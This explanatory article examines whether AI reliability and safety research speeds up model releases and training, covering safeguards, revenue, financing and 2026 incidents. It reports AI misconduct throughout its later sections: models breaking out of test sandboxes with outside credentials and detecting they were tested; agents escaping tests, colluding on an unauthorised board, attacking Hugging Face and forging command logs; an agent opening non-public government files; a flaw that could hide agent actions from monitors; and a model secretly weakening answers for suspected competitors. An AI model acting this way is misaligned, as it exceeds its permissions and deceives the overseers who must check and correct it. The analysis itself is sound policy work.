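Apple delayed its new Siri to meet its own standard of quality, not a danger threshold. In June 2024 it showed a voice assistant that would draw on people's messages and emails and take actions inside their apps. In March 2025 it told the blog Daring Fireball that the features would take longer than it had thought. Bloomberg reported that month that a senior Siri manager had told staff the features worked properly only between two thirds and 80% of the time. In June 2025 Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, told the Wall Street Journal that releasing something with an unacceptable error rate would have disappointed customers more than the delay did.

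By Apple's own account, unreliability delayed the new Siri, but there is much less reason to think that a lack of safety research was the cause. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the first design was too limited to reach the quality Apple wanted, so engineers moved to a second one. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help to power the new Siri. A redesign and a stronger model are ordinary product development. Simon Willison suspected at the time that Apple was also worried about prompt injection, but he was guessing, and Apple's explanation didn't mention it.

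### Which fixes made the difference

A release can most easily be credited to a safety fix when the company named the condition beforehand and still withholds anything that lacks the fix. Claude in Chrome meets the first criterion, because Anthropic called for lower attack success rates before a wider release. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra meet both criteria.

| Case | Condition known beforehand | What else changed | Part played by safety work |
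|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic's promise in April | Newer and cheaper model | Made the general release possible |
| Fable 5's return, July 2026 | None | Promises to the government | Helped, by an unknown amount |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's framework | More testing and tighter internal security | Very probably made the release possible |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | OpenAI's framework | Fewer errors, lower price | Probably necessary, but already built |
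| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying within authorised scope | Not released as planned | Tests stopped the release |
| Siri | Apple's own quality standard | New design, Google's models | No sign that it was decisive |

In the two strongest cases, the fix was a safeguard against misuse, so neither shows that more accurate or more honest models get released sooner. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though, by its own account, the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to lie.

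Anthropic has also released models that broke out of their test environments. It tests its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment for testing software, which it deliberately weakens. Most of the tasks are impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had already released the earlier two versions, at least to approved partners. The 3.1% may understate Mythos 5.2's tendency to escape, because it suspected more often than its predecessors that it was being tested.

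### What safeguards cost

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure must have been far higher for biologists, since the model passed most of their questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted overly broad safeguards, which inconvenienced users, so that it could release the model sooner. The classifier that helped bring Fable back in July flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding.

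Some customers objected to measures other than blocking. Fable 5 originally gave users suspected of developing competing AI models deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Developers found this disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page document and accused Anthropic of sabotage, according to *Grounded*, a newsletter's account of the launch. Anthropic apologised within two days and made the restriction visible, but kept it. Businesses also disliked a rule that let Anthropic store their data for 30 days to look for misuse. In September, Anthropic responded with a system that it says protects privacy as well as storing nothing would, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

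There is some evidence of lost business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. His account covers only one company's users, and he would earn money if customers spread their work across several models.

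False alarms can be worse for agents than for chatbots. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task run through the developer interface stops. The risk of a wrongful stop accumulates over a long task, as does the risk of an agent's own errors, so a safeguard that helps a model qualify for release can make the product less reliable.

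Classifiers also take computing power. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that an early version added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, though newer versions may be cheaper. Developers have to pay staff as well. After Fable's suspension, Anthropic began setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks.

Some safeguards have quickly become less disruptive. Anthropic said Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. If both announcements measured the same thing, biology blocks have fallen to about 9% of their original level and cybersecurity blocks to about 16%.

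Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. If that is right, the improvement since September has made the product more useful but not safer. Safety staff do this work, but it should be counted as commercial. It may also help preserve the safeguards, because a company that keeps losing customers to false alarms has a good reason to loosen its safeguards.

### Whether the gate binds

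Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its technical report on Mythos Preview that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The condition that Fable 5 met for release therefore came from a separate promise, which Anthropic had made when it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the promise, but it could have dropped it without breaking the policy.

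The policy had become weaker two months before. Older versions tied each danger threshold to a required level of protection. Anthropic still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but since February 2026 it has put more weight on an overall judgement of risk. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This exception matters because companies in a close race are the most tempted to release early.

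The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's decisions about thresholds come down to "vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. He disputes its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. Shortly before the model came out, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic may be right, because METR's figure refers to a different internal model of similar ability, and faster research isn't quite the same as faster progress. Since the estimate was so close to the threshold, though, the decision depended heavily on the judgement of a company that wanted to sell the model.

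How strictly a company holds to its release conditions affects both how much safety research contributes to a release and how much harm it prevents. If Anthropic would never have released Fable 5 without safeguards, the people who built them deserve much of the credit, or blame, for putting the model on the market. If competition would soon have led Anthropic to release it anyway, they brought the release forward only a little but prevented much more harm, because the model would otherwise have been released without protection. Critics who say the research made the release possible are assuming that Anthropic would have kept its word.

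Anthropic's own staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review and three and a half months before the public could buy Fable 5. Holding back a release delays the revenue from a model, but it doesn't stop the developer from using that model to build the next one. OpenAI's framework, as written, also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

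## How revenue from deployment pays for larger training runs

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all of its operating costs, including research. But AI developers still raise far more from investors than they earn from sales. Better reliability could therefore speed up training either by increasing sales or by persuading investors to provide money early because they expect sales to grow. The second route brings in more money, but neither works quickly because computing capacity takes a long time to build.

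### What the revenue figures measure

Most published revenue figures are run rates, meaning a company's latest month of sales multiplied by 12. When sales are rising fast, the run rate is well above what the company earned over the past year. For example, OpenAI's run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, but its revenue for the year was $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

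| Company | Date | Figure | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion run rate | Company figure |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion run rate | Company figure |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Near $70 billion run rate | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | $50 billion run rate | Unnamed source |
| Anthropic | Start of 2025 | About $1 billion run rate | Company figure |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over $47 billion run rate | Company figure |
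| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion revenue | Stock-market filing |

The last two OpenAI figures conflict. Axios reported the higher one in September. In October, OpenAI told investors that its run rate had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by year-end, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Axios may have mistaken a forecast for a current figure, or the two figures may measure different things. The lower figure is safer to use.

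Anthropic's latest figure is much firmer, because the company had to publish a prospectus when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and it can be sued over false statements in that document. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter and equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If revenue kept growing at that rate, it would multiply by about 4.6 in a year.

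### From customers to training runs

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the company's spending in the first half of 2026. Out of every $100 of sales, Anthropic spent about $15 running Claude for paying customers and about $20 on marketing and on fees to partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Claude. That left about $66, of which Anthropic spent an estimated $36 or more on computing power for training, research and its own staff's use of Claude. Salaries and other costs slightly exceeded the rest, leaving an operating loss of $693 million on sales of $16.3 billion.

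Sales have only recently begun to pay for research. In 2024 Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was minus 94%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. The company spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar of revenue, so on average an extra customer left less money for training. The margin rose to 12% in the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later. If reliability research won Anthropic customers in 2024, it could have paid for training only by making investors more willing to fund the company.

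Even in 2025, Anthropic's sales fell well short of its costs. Before the company's IPO filing, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, estimated that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development that year. Sales left only about $1.8 billion after the cost of running its models for customers. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) later reported total operating expenses of $12.65 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

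OpenAI spent more on research and development in 2025 than it earned in revenue. It spent $19 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?*. ITWeb's *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* gives a second-hand figure of 33% for the company's adjusted gross margin, down from 40% in 2024. If that figure is right, gross profit covered a little over $4 billion of the $19 billion. Not all of the shortfall was cash, since OpenAI's loss excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items was $8 billion.

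Training runs don't necessarily grow in proportion to research budgets. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing costs at all three companies it examined. Developers need much of the rest for experiments, which also help to produce stronger models. A larger budget can therefore still speed up AI progress, but its effect is harder to predict than the effect of buying a bigger run.

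### Capital ahead of revenue

In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders have since committed to the project.

About $34.5 billion of the financing is for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when customers install more TPUs, has promised to cover much of the lenders' loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and is repaid last, so lenders charge 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with partial support from Google.

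Lenders arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026, relying on the company's future payments, the value of the chips and the promises of richer suppliers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth for leading developers. If that is right, a few more paying customers would have made little difference to how many chips Anthropic could order.

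By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion, according to prospectus figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. So far, then, most of the money has reassured suppliers and hasn't paid for any training. The share sale and a private placement brought in another $107 billion, more than three times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year.

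Anthropic has committed even more, about $895 billion, to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months. At the third quarter's pace, a year's sales would be about $68 billion. Partner fees and marketing would take a fifth of that, leaving about $55 billion, $15 billion less than the commitments due. Anthropic has ample cash to cover the difference for a year or two, but it can't meet the later commitments unless it grows a great deal.

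OpenAI also depends on investors. By June 2026 it had raised over $185 billion since its founding and was forecast to use up more than $100 billion by 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). The $100 billion is almost eight times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The forecast may be out of date after this year's growth in sales, but it shows roughly how far OpenAI expected its spending to exceed its revenue.

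Current sales also affect how much money investors will provide. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. After a briefing on its finances later that month, they cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that quarterly growth slowed from about 140% to 45%. The shares Anthropic eventually sold to the public for $81 billion would have raised about $108 billion at a $2 trillion valuation. The difference of about $27 billion is more than one and a half times its revenue for the quarter. Other AI shares were also falling, so slower growth probably explains only part of the drop, but a change in investors' expectations can affect funding more than the sales that prompted it.

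Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Google has invested about $23 billion and Amazon about $18 billion, and both sell Anthropic computing power and resell Claude. They may accept a poor return on their shares if the investment brings enough business to their data centres, so they have less reason than other investors to wait for proof that Claude is reliable.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

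In its prospectus, Anthropic says it believes that building "reliable, trustworthy, and secure" systems is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it" (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025).

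But the prospectus also says that the returns on safety spending are unclear. It attributes growth in usage, and therefore revenue, to new models, and describes constant releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. It doesn't say how much of the growth came from fewer errors rather than greater ability. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in one sample week in July. That share is a poor measure of how much the company values reliability, since ordinary product training can also reduce mistakes.

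Anthropic warns investors that mishandling AI safety could harm its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds that a serious accident at any leading developer could provoke a public backlash and regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. If so, research that prevents an accident at a rival also protects Anthropic's revenue, so publishing a safety method can be in its commercial interest.

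Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks such losses are. Anthropic was also trying to sell shares, so its claim that the market will reward reliability calls for even more caution, while its statement that returns are unclear is more credible.

### How much sooner the money arrives

Suppose reliability research permanently raises a company's revenue by a fraction g, and revenue is multiplying by G each year. The company then reaches any given level of revenue sooner by

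days gained = 365 × ln(1 + g) / ln G

If a company's revenue is growing tenfold a year, it rises by 5% in about eight days, so gaining an extra 5% puts the company about eight days ahead of where it would have been.

| Yearly growth in revenue | 5% gain | 50% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 16 days | 135 days |
| 4.6 times (Anthropic's third-quarter pace) | 12 days | 97 days |
| 10 times | 8 days | 64 days |

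The faster revenue is growing, the fewer days a given increase in sales brings spending forward. In a boom, a safety project has to increase sales a lot to bring spending forward by more than a few weeks. For comparison, Christiano and Habryka's guesses for how much the whole ChatGPT launch sped up the arrival of AGI ranged from one week to 16 weeks.

The table's results depend on the assumptions that training spending rises immediately and in proportion to revenue, that suppliers can provide the chips, and that the gain doesn't change the later growth rate. Other assumptions can make the effect larger or smaller. If sales pay for only half of training and investors don't respond, a 5% gain in revenue raises training spending by 2.5%, so spending reaches a given level four days earlier at tenfold growth, or eight days earlier at threefold growth.

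Progress also comes from better methods, not just money. Suppose larger computing budgets and better methods each contribute a threefold improvement a year, and extra revenue increases only the budgets. A 5% gain in revenue then brings a given level of ability forward by about 8 days, rather than the 16 days it would if larger budgets were the only source of progress.

A strong feedback loop would instead enlarge the original increase. If each extra 1% spent on training later raised revenue by 0.5%, the original 5% would lead to another 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, adding up to about 10%. The number of days would roughly double. Investors who took a 5% rise as a sign of faster growth to come could increase it much further.

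Nobody has measured how much revenue any piece of reliability research adds. A fix that leads a few firms to stop reviewing an agent's work might add well under 5% to a developer's sales, while making a model presentable enough to sell at all could add far more than 50%.

### Chips and electricity

Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than computing power to meet it. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so extra revenue in late 2026 would mostly pay for machines that come online in late 2027 or 2028. It can rent some capacity at short notice, but usually at a higher price.

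This shortage was partly the result of a forecasting error. In 2025 Anthropic expected to earn $15.2 billion in all of 2026, and it earned more than that in six months. A more reliable Claude might have attracted more customers, but Anthropic would have struggled to serve them. Its paying customers and its researchers share the same machines, so a sudden rise in use can take computing power from research in the short run. So far that hasn't stopped research from growing. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44% a year earlier.

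More money may also just move chips between developers. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia capacity from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok. To the extent that SpaceXAI would otherwise have trained its own models on those chips, the deal speeds up Anthropic and slows SpaceXAI. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus warns that Anthropic competes for computing power with much richer companies and that most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan. Efforts to build enough manufacturing capacity elsewhere are at an early stage.

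Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A leading developer with more revenue could therefore expand for some time by outbidding other users for chips, even if the total supply grew slowly, provided those users were willing to give theirs up.

Data centres need electricity as well as chips. Anthropic's suppliers spread its buildout over five sites and several developers because land with permits and a large power connection is scarce. High prices encourage companies to build more factories and power stations, so revenue can eventually ease these shortages. But construction takes years, and the table above measures a gain's effect in days.

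Slow growth is dangerous for a company that has committed in advance to buying computing power. Amodei said on a podcast early this year that if growth was fivefold instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt", because he would have bought computing power for customers he didn't have. A failure that drove buyers away could therefore slow Anthropic's training more than an equally large success would speed it up. It might not slow the whole industry as much, since the chips would still exist and lenders would want somebody to rent them.

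A developer can also have the money for a training run and still delay it. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Better security would have let that training happen sooner, even with no additional revenue.

### Use that produces little value

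Customers won't keep paying for AI that doesn't help them produce more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, there was no corresponding rise in downloads. Programmers may have written code that nobody needed, or testing and coordination may have delayed the rest of the work, as the O-ring model would predict.

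Many of Anthropic's customers pay for how much text and code Claude reads and writes, so the company earns money from their use whether or not it leads to a finished product. By September 2026, customers who were already paying a year earlier had increased their combined spending about ninefold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But many large clients have no long-term contract and could cut back quickly if extra code didn't produce extra sales. A lack of extra sales would fit the flat profits in McKinsey's surveys.

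When customers pay by use, better reliability can also reduce revenue. Suppose a firm runs an agent until an automatic test passes, and each attempt is independent and costs the same. At a 50% success rate, the firm pays for two attempts per finished job on average. At 80%, it pays for 1.25. The developer then earns 37.5% less per job, and its customers have to order 60% more finished jobs before its revenue recovers. They may well do so, because lower costs make more jobs worth doing, but a firm with a fixed amount of work would spend less.

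### Models that connect money to AI progress

In GATE, a model of the whole economy that Epoch AI published in 2025, investment buys more computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Investment in the model depends on AI's expected future benefits, so spending can rise before revenue does. The model also includes costs for expanding too quickly, which slow the buildup.

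In GATE, AI can take over a task once developers have trained it with enough computing power and good enough methods. The model has no separate parameter for whether buyers trust the AI. A modeler could represent reliability research by lowering the amount of training each task needs, but would have to guess by how much, and the results would depend heavily on that guess.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also used a much simpler method, which extends the growth in AI companies' revenue until it approaches the size of the world economy. Starting from Anthropic's $68 billion a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion in a little over three years if it grew tenfold a year, nearly five years if it grew 4.6-fold, and between six and seven if it grew threefold. No company has ever grown that fast for so long. The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting revenue.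 Adding 5% to current revenue would move it by only a week or two.

This method treats revenue as a sign of what AI can do. But revenue can also rise because an existing model has become easier to sell, and critics say safety research has this effect. If they are right, some revenue growth reflects buyers' trust rather than new abilities, and extrapolating from it will give dates that are too early.

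## Unreliability as a brake and a source of warnings

If making AI more reliable speeds up its development, leaving it unreliable should slow development, and some people see two benefits in that. Faults discourage firms from handing work to AI and keep people checking its output, which gives society more time to prepare for stronger systems. Developers, the public and governments also learn what could go wrong later from faults that appear while little is at stake. In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations, which tested both ideas. The incidents led to investigations and proposals for new laws, but they delayed training by only a few weeks. The agents were also good at what they were doing, so the incidents are weak evidence for the value of ordinary mistakes.

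### How much time faults buy

In the cost model, if agents never exceeded a 90% success rate, a person would, at least in theory, always check their work, and developers would earn less from the agents.

Ord's half-life model gives a rough idea of the time gained. If agents failed twice as often per minute of work without reliability research, their time horizons would be half as long. If horizons double every four months, firms would wait four more months for an equally dependable agent. If agents failed ten times as often, the wait would be about 13 months. Both figures assume that general progress continues at the same speed.

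Extra months help only if someone uses them. Alignment research that must be done in sequence would benefit, but a government with no plans for AI rules would still start late.

Faults also slow customers more than they slow the companies that build the strongest models. OpenAI's researchers rely on agents that fail at most of their longer tasks, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview months before the public could buy anything comparable. Investors have paid for developers' computing capacity long before sales could cover it. Customers don't always keep checking what agents do, either. Some Claude Code users bypassed all permission checks.

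### Learning from visible failures

People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an event caused by AI that greatly increases concern about human extinction or a similar catastrophe. *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term to a 2019 article by Christiano. Its example is an AI system that tries to take over a data centre and fails before doing much harm. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that slow or uneven progress towards powerful AI makes such events more likely, because it leaves more opportunities for something to go wrong before people lose control completely.

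There is an encouraging precedent in computer security for learning from failures. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, an early computer worm caused far more disruption than its author intended, and the American government responded by creating the first Computer Emergency Response Team. But people kept connecting more computers, and better security probably made them more willing to do so. The two benefits of unreliability therefore conflict, because people who learn from a fault usually fix it, and the fix removes a reason to slow deployment.

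The alignment researcher John Wentworth worries about developers fixing only the faults they can see. He describes engineering as a loop in which people build something, notice what goes wrong and improve it. If that loop works for AI, he thinks humanity probably survives without any help from safety researchers, because customers complain and companies respond. Extra research matters where the loop fails, and one basic reason it fails is that problems stay hidden. He singles out RLHF for making problems less visible. It rewards answers that look good to raters, so it can remove the faults they notice and leave those they miss. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly criticises companies for retraining a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

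Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one run in 10,000. A developer who watches 100,000 runs before release should see about ten cases. If training then cuts the rate to one in a million, the developer has about a 90% chance of seeing none in another test of the same size. Over 100 million runs, customers would still see about 100 cases, down from 10,000 with the original agent. But the developer may take the clean test as proof that the problem is gone, and give the agent access to systems where a single case would be a disaster.

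Critics replied that Wentworth distinguishes too sharply between problems that trial and error can solve and problems that it can't. Researchers can sometimes make a hidden problem visible, for instance by building a fault into a small model and checking whether their methods find it. His argument suggests that safety researchers should spend less time improving products and more time exposing faults that customers would never report, but it gives companies no reason to leave products faulty.

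Even a visible failure is a warning only to people who interpret it as one. The writer Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a remark quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. He was discussing Microsoft's hostile Bing chatbot of 2023, which some people took as a warning and others as a minor bug that Microsoft could easily patch.

Sceptics may need a lot of convincing. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock of people who disagreed about AI risk. They disagreed most about whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1% to only 1%. Another researcher said it would take an AI seizing control of a data centre to change their mind, by which point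 it would probably be too late.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents' hacking abilities in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents got out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises an assessment by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test scored them. Some agents also falsified the record of the commands they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, though METR said these were small in scale.

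On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The Australian incident happened in June, but the public learned of it only in September. OpenAI had asked an agent to collect public health data. The agent accessed three government websites and opened non-public files containing general data on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, but did not obtain patients' confidential personal data. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September through a public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

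Later in September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI also reviewed its models' earlier activity and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What the incidents changed

Many events that followed these incidents were not caused by them, so the table separates responses that cite an incident from those with other or mixed causes.

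| Response | Cause | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Followed the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI was also worried about Astra's cyber abilities | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI's September training pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | Ended after 11 days |
| US Senate investigation | Cites the Hugging Face attack | One hearing, no law |
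| Australian government review | Cites the Medicare breach | Government accepted 18 recommendations, no law yet |
| Australian parliamentary inquiry | Began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, then cited it | 46 recommendations, no law yet |
| Amodei's call to pace AI development | At least partly AI's growing role in AI research | Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators |
| White House accord | General concern about AI safety | Voluntary |
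| Senate hearings planned for 2027 | Cites a government test of chatbots | Not yet held |

The pauses relate most directly to the brake argument. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* links the first pause to the Hugging Face attack. That pause covered training aimed at deployment, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. But OpenAI was also slowing work on Astra because of its cyber abilities, so it might have paused some of this training anyway.

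The September pause was more clearly due to security concerns. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models, then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed on 1 October with frontier training cut off from the internet (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses from a separate review, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

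The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 15% in 25 days. The actual loss of progress could be smaller, because OpenAI could continue other research during the August pause and rival companies could keep training throughout. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been shelved for longer than either pause lasted.

Australia went furthest towards new rules. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* gives OpenAI's report of "mis-aligned activity" as the reason for the government's review. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new regulator. He said companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the recommendation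 was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

Much of this was under way before the breach became public. The terms of reference mention AI standards that the government was already developing. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that ministers had already planned to introduce legislation on frontier AI by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. The breach probably added urgency and some specific proposals, including a possible criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct. This fits an observation in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* that crises create opportunities for new policy, but that the policies adopted are often ready-made ones that look easy.

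The parliamentary inquiry also changed course. Parliament set up the committee in August, and in October the committee cited the breach in a letter to Albanese calling for independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee made 46 recommendations in its final report. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) points out that none of them changes the law by itself.

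In the United States, the incidents drew attention from both parties but produced no federal law. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. He called OpenAI "reckless" for letting the tests continue after it had detected the agents' behaviour, although METR's assessment hadn't established when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend Hawley's hearing on 30 September, where senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley also wants to make companies pay for damage their agents cause, which puts him at odds with much of his party, according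 to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Other events make it harder to credit the incidents alone. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in the same week that Hawley opened his investigation. He said the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Lawmakers seemed to be responding to him as well as to the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which raised a concern that doesn't depend on any break-in by an agent. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry".

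OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning about the risks of more capable AI and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including incident reporting. Its support may reflect commercial interest as well as a lesson learned, because a large company can probably afford to comply more easily than a small competitor. The support still makes such rules easier to pass.

The incidents seem to have done little commercial damage. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the months when most of them became public, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face attack. Revenue might have grown faster without the incidents, but AI customers had little reason to buy less, because the break-ins mostly affected other organisations.

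Political support for slowing down is also limited. President Trump said in September that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The accord he signed with six technology executives days later relies mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but lawmakers haven't agreed on which proposals to enact. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* lists mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluation and a way to shut systems down among the leading ideas.

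### Mistakes and competent misbehaviour

An agent that books the wrong flight or invents a court case has failed at its task. Better models and more reliability research should make such failures rarer. In competent misbehaviour, by contrast, the agent skilfully does something it shouldn't, and an agent that makes fewer errors may be better at this.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack misbehaved competently. Hundreds of them shared discoveries and ran experiments for one another, and some disguised what they had done. A simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the disguises well, since an agent that thinks it has permission has little reason to hide its actions. The attack would probably have been more effective if the agents had made fewer ordinary mistakes.

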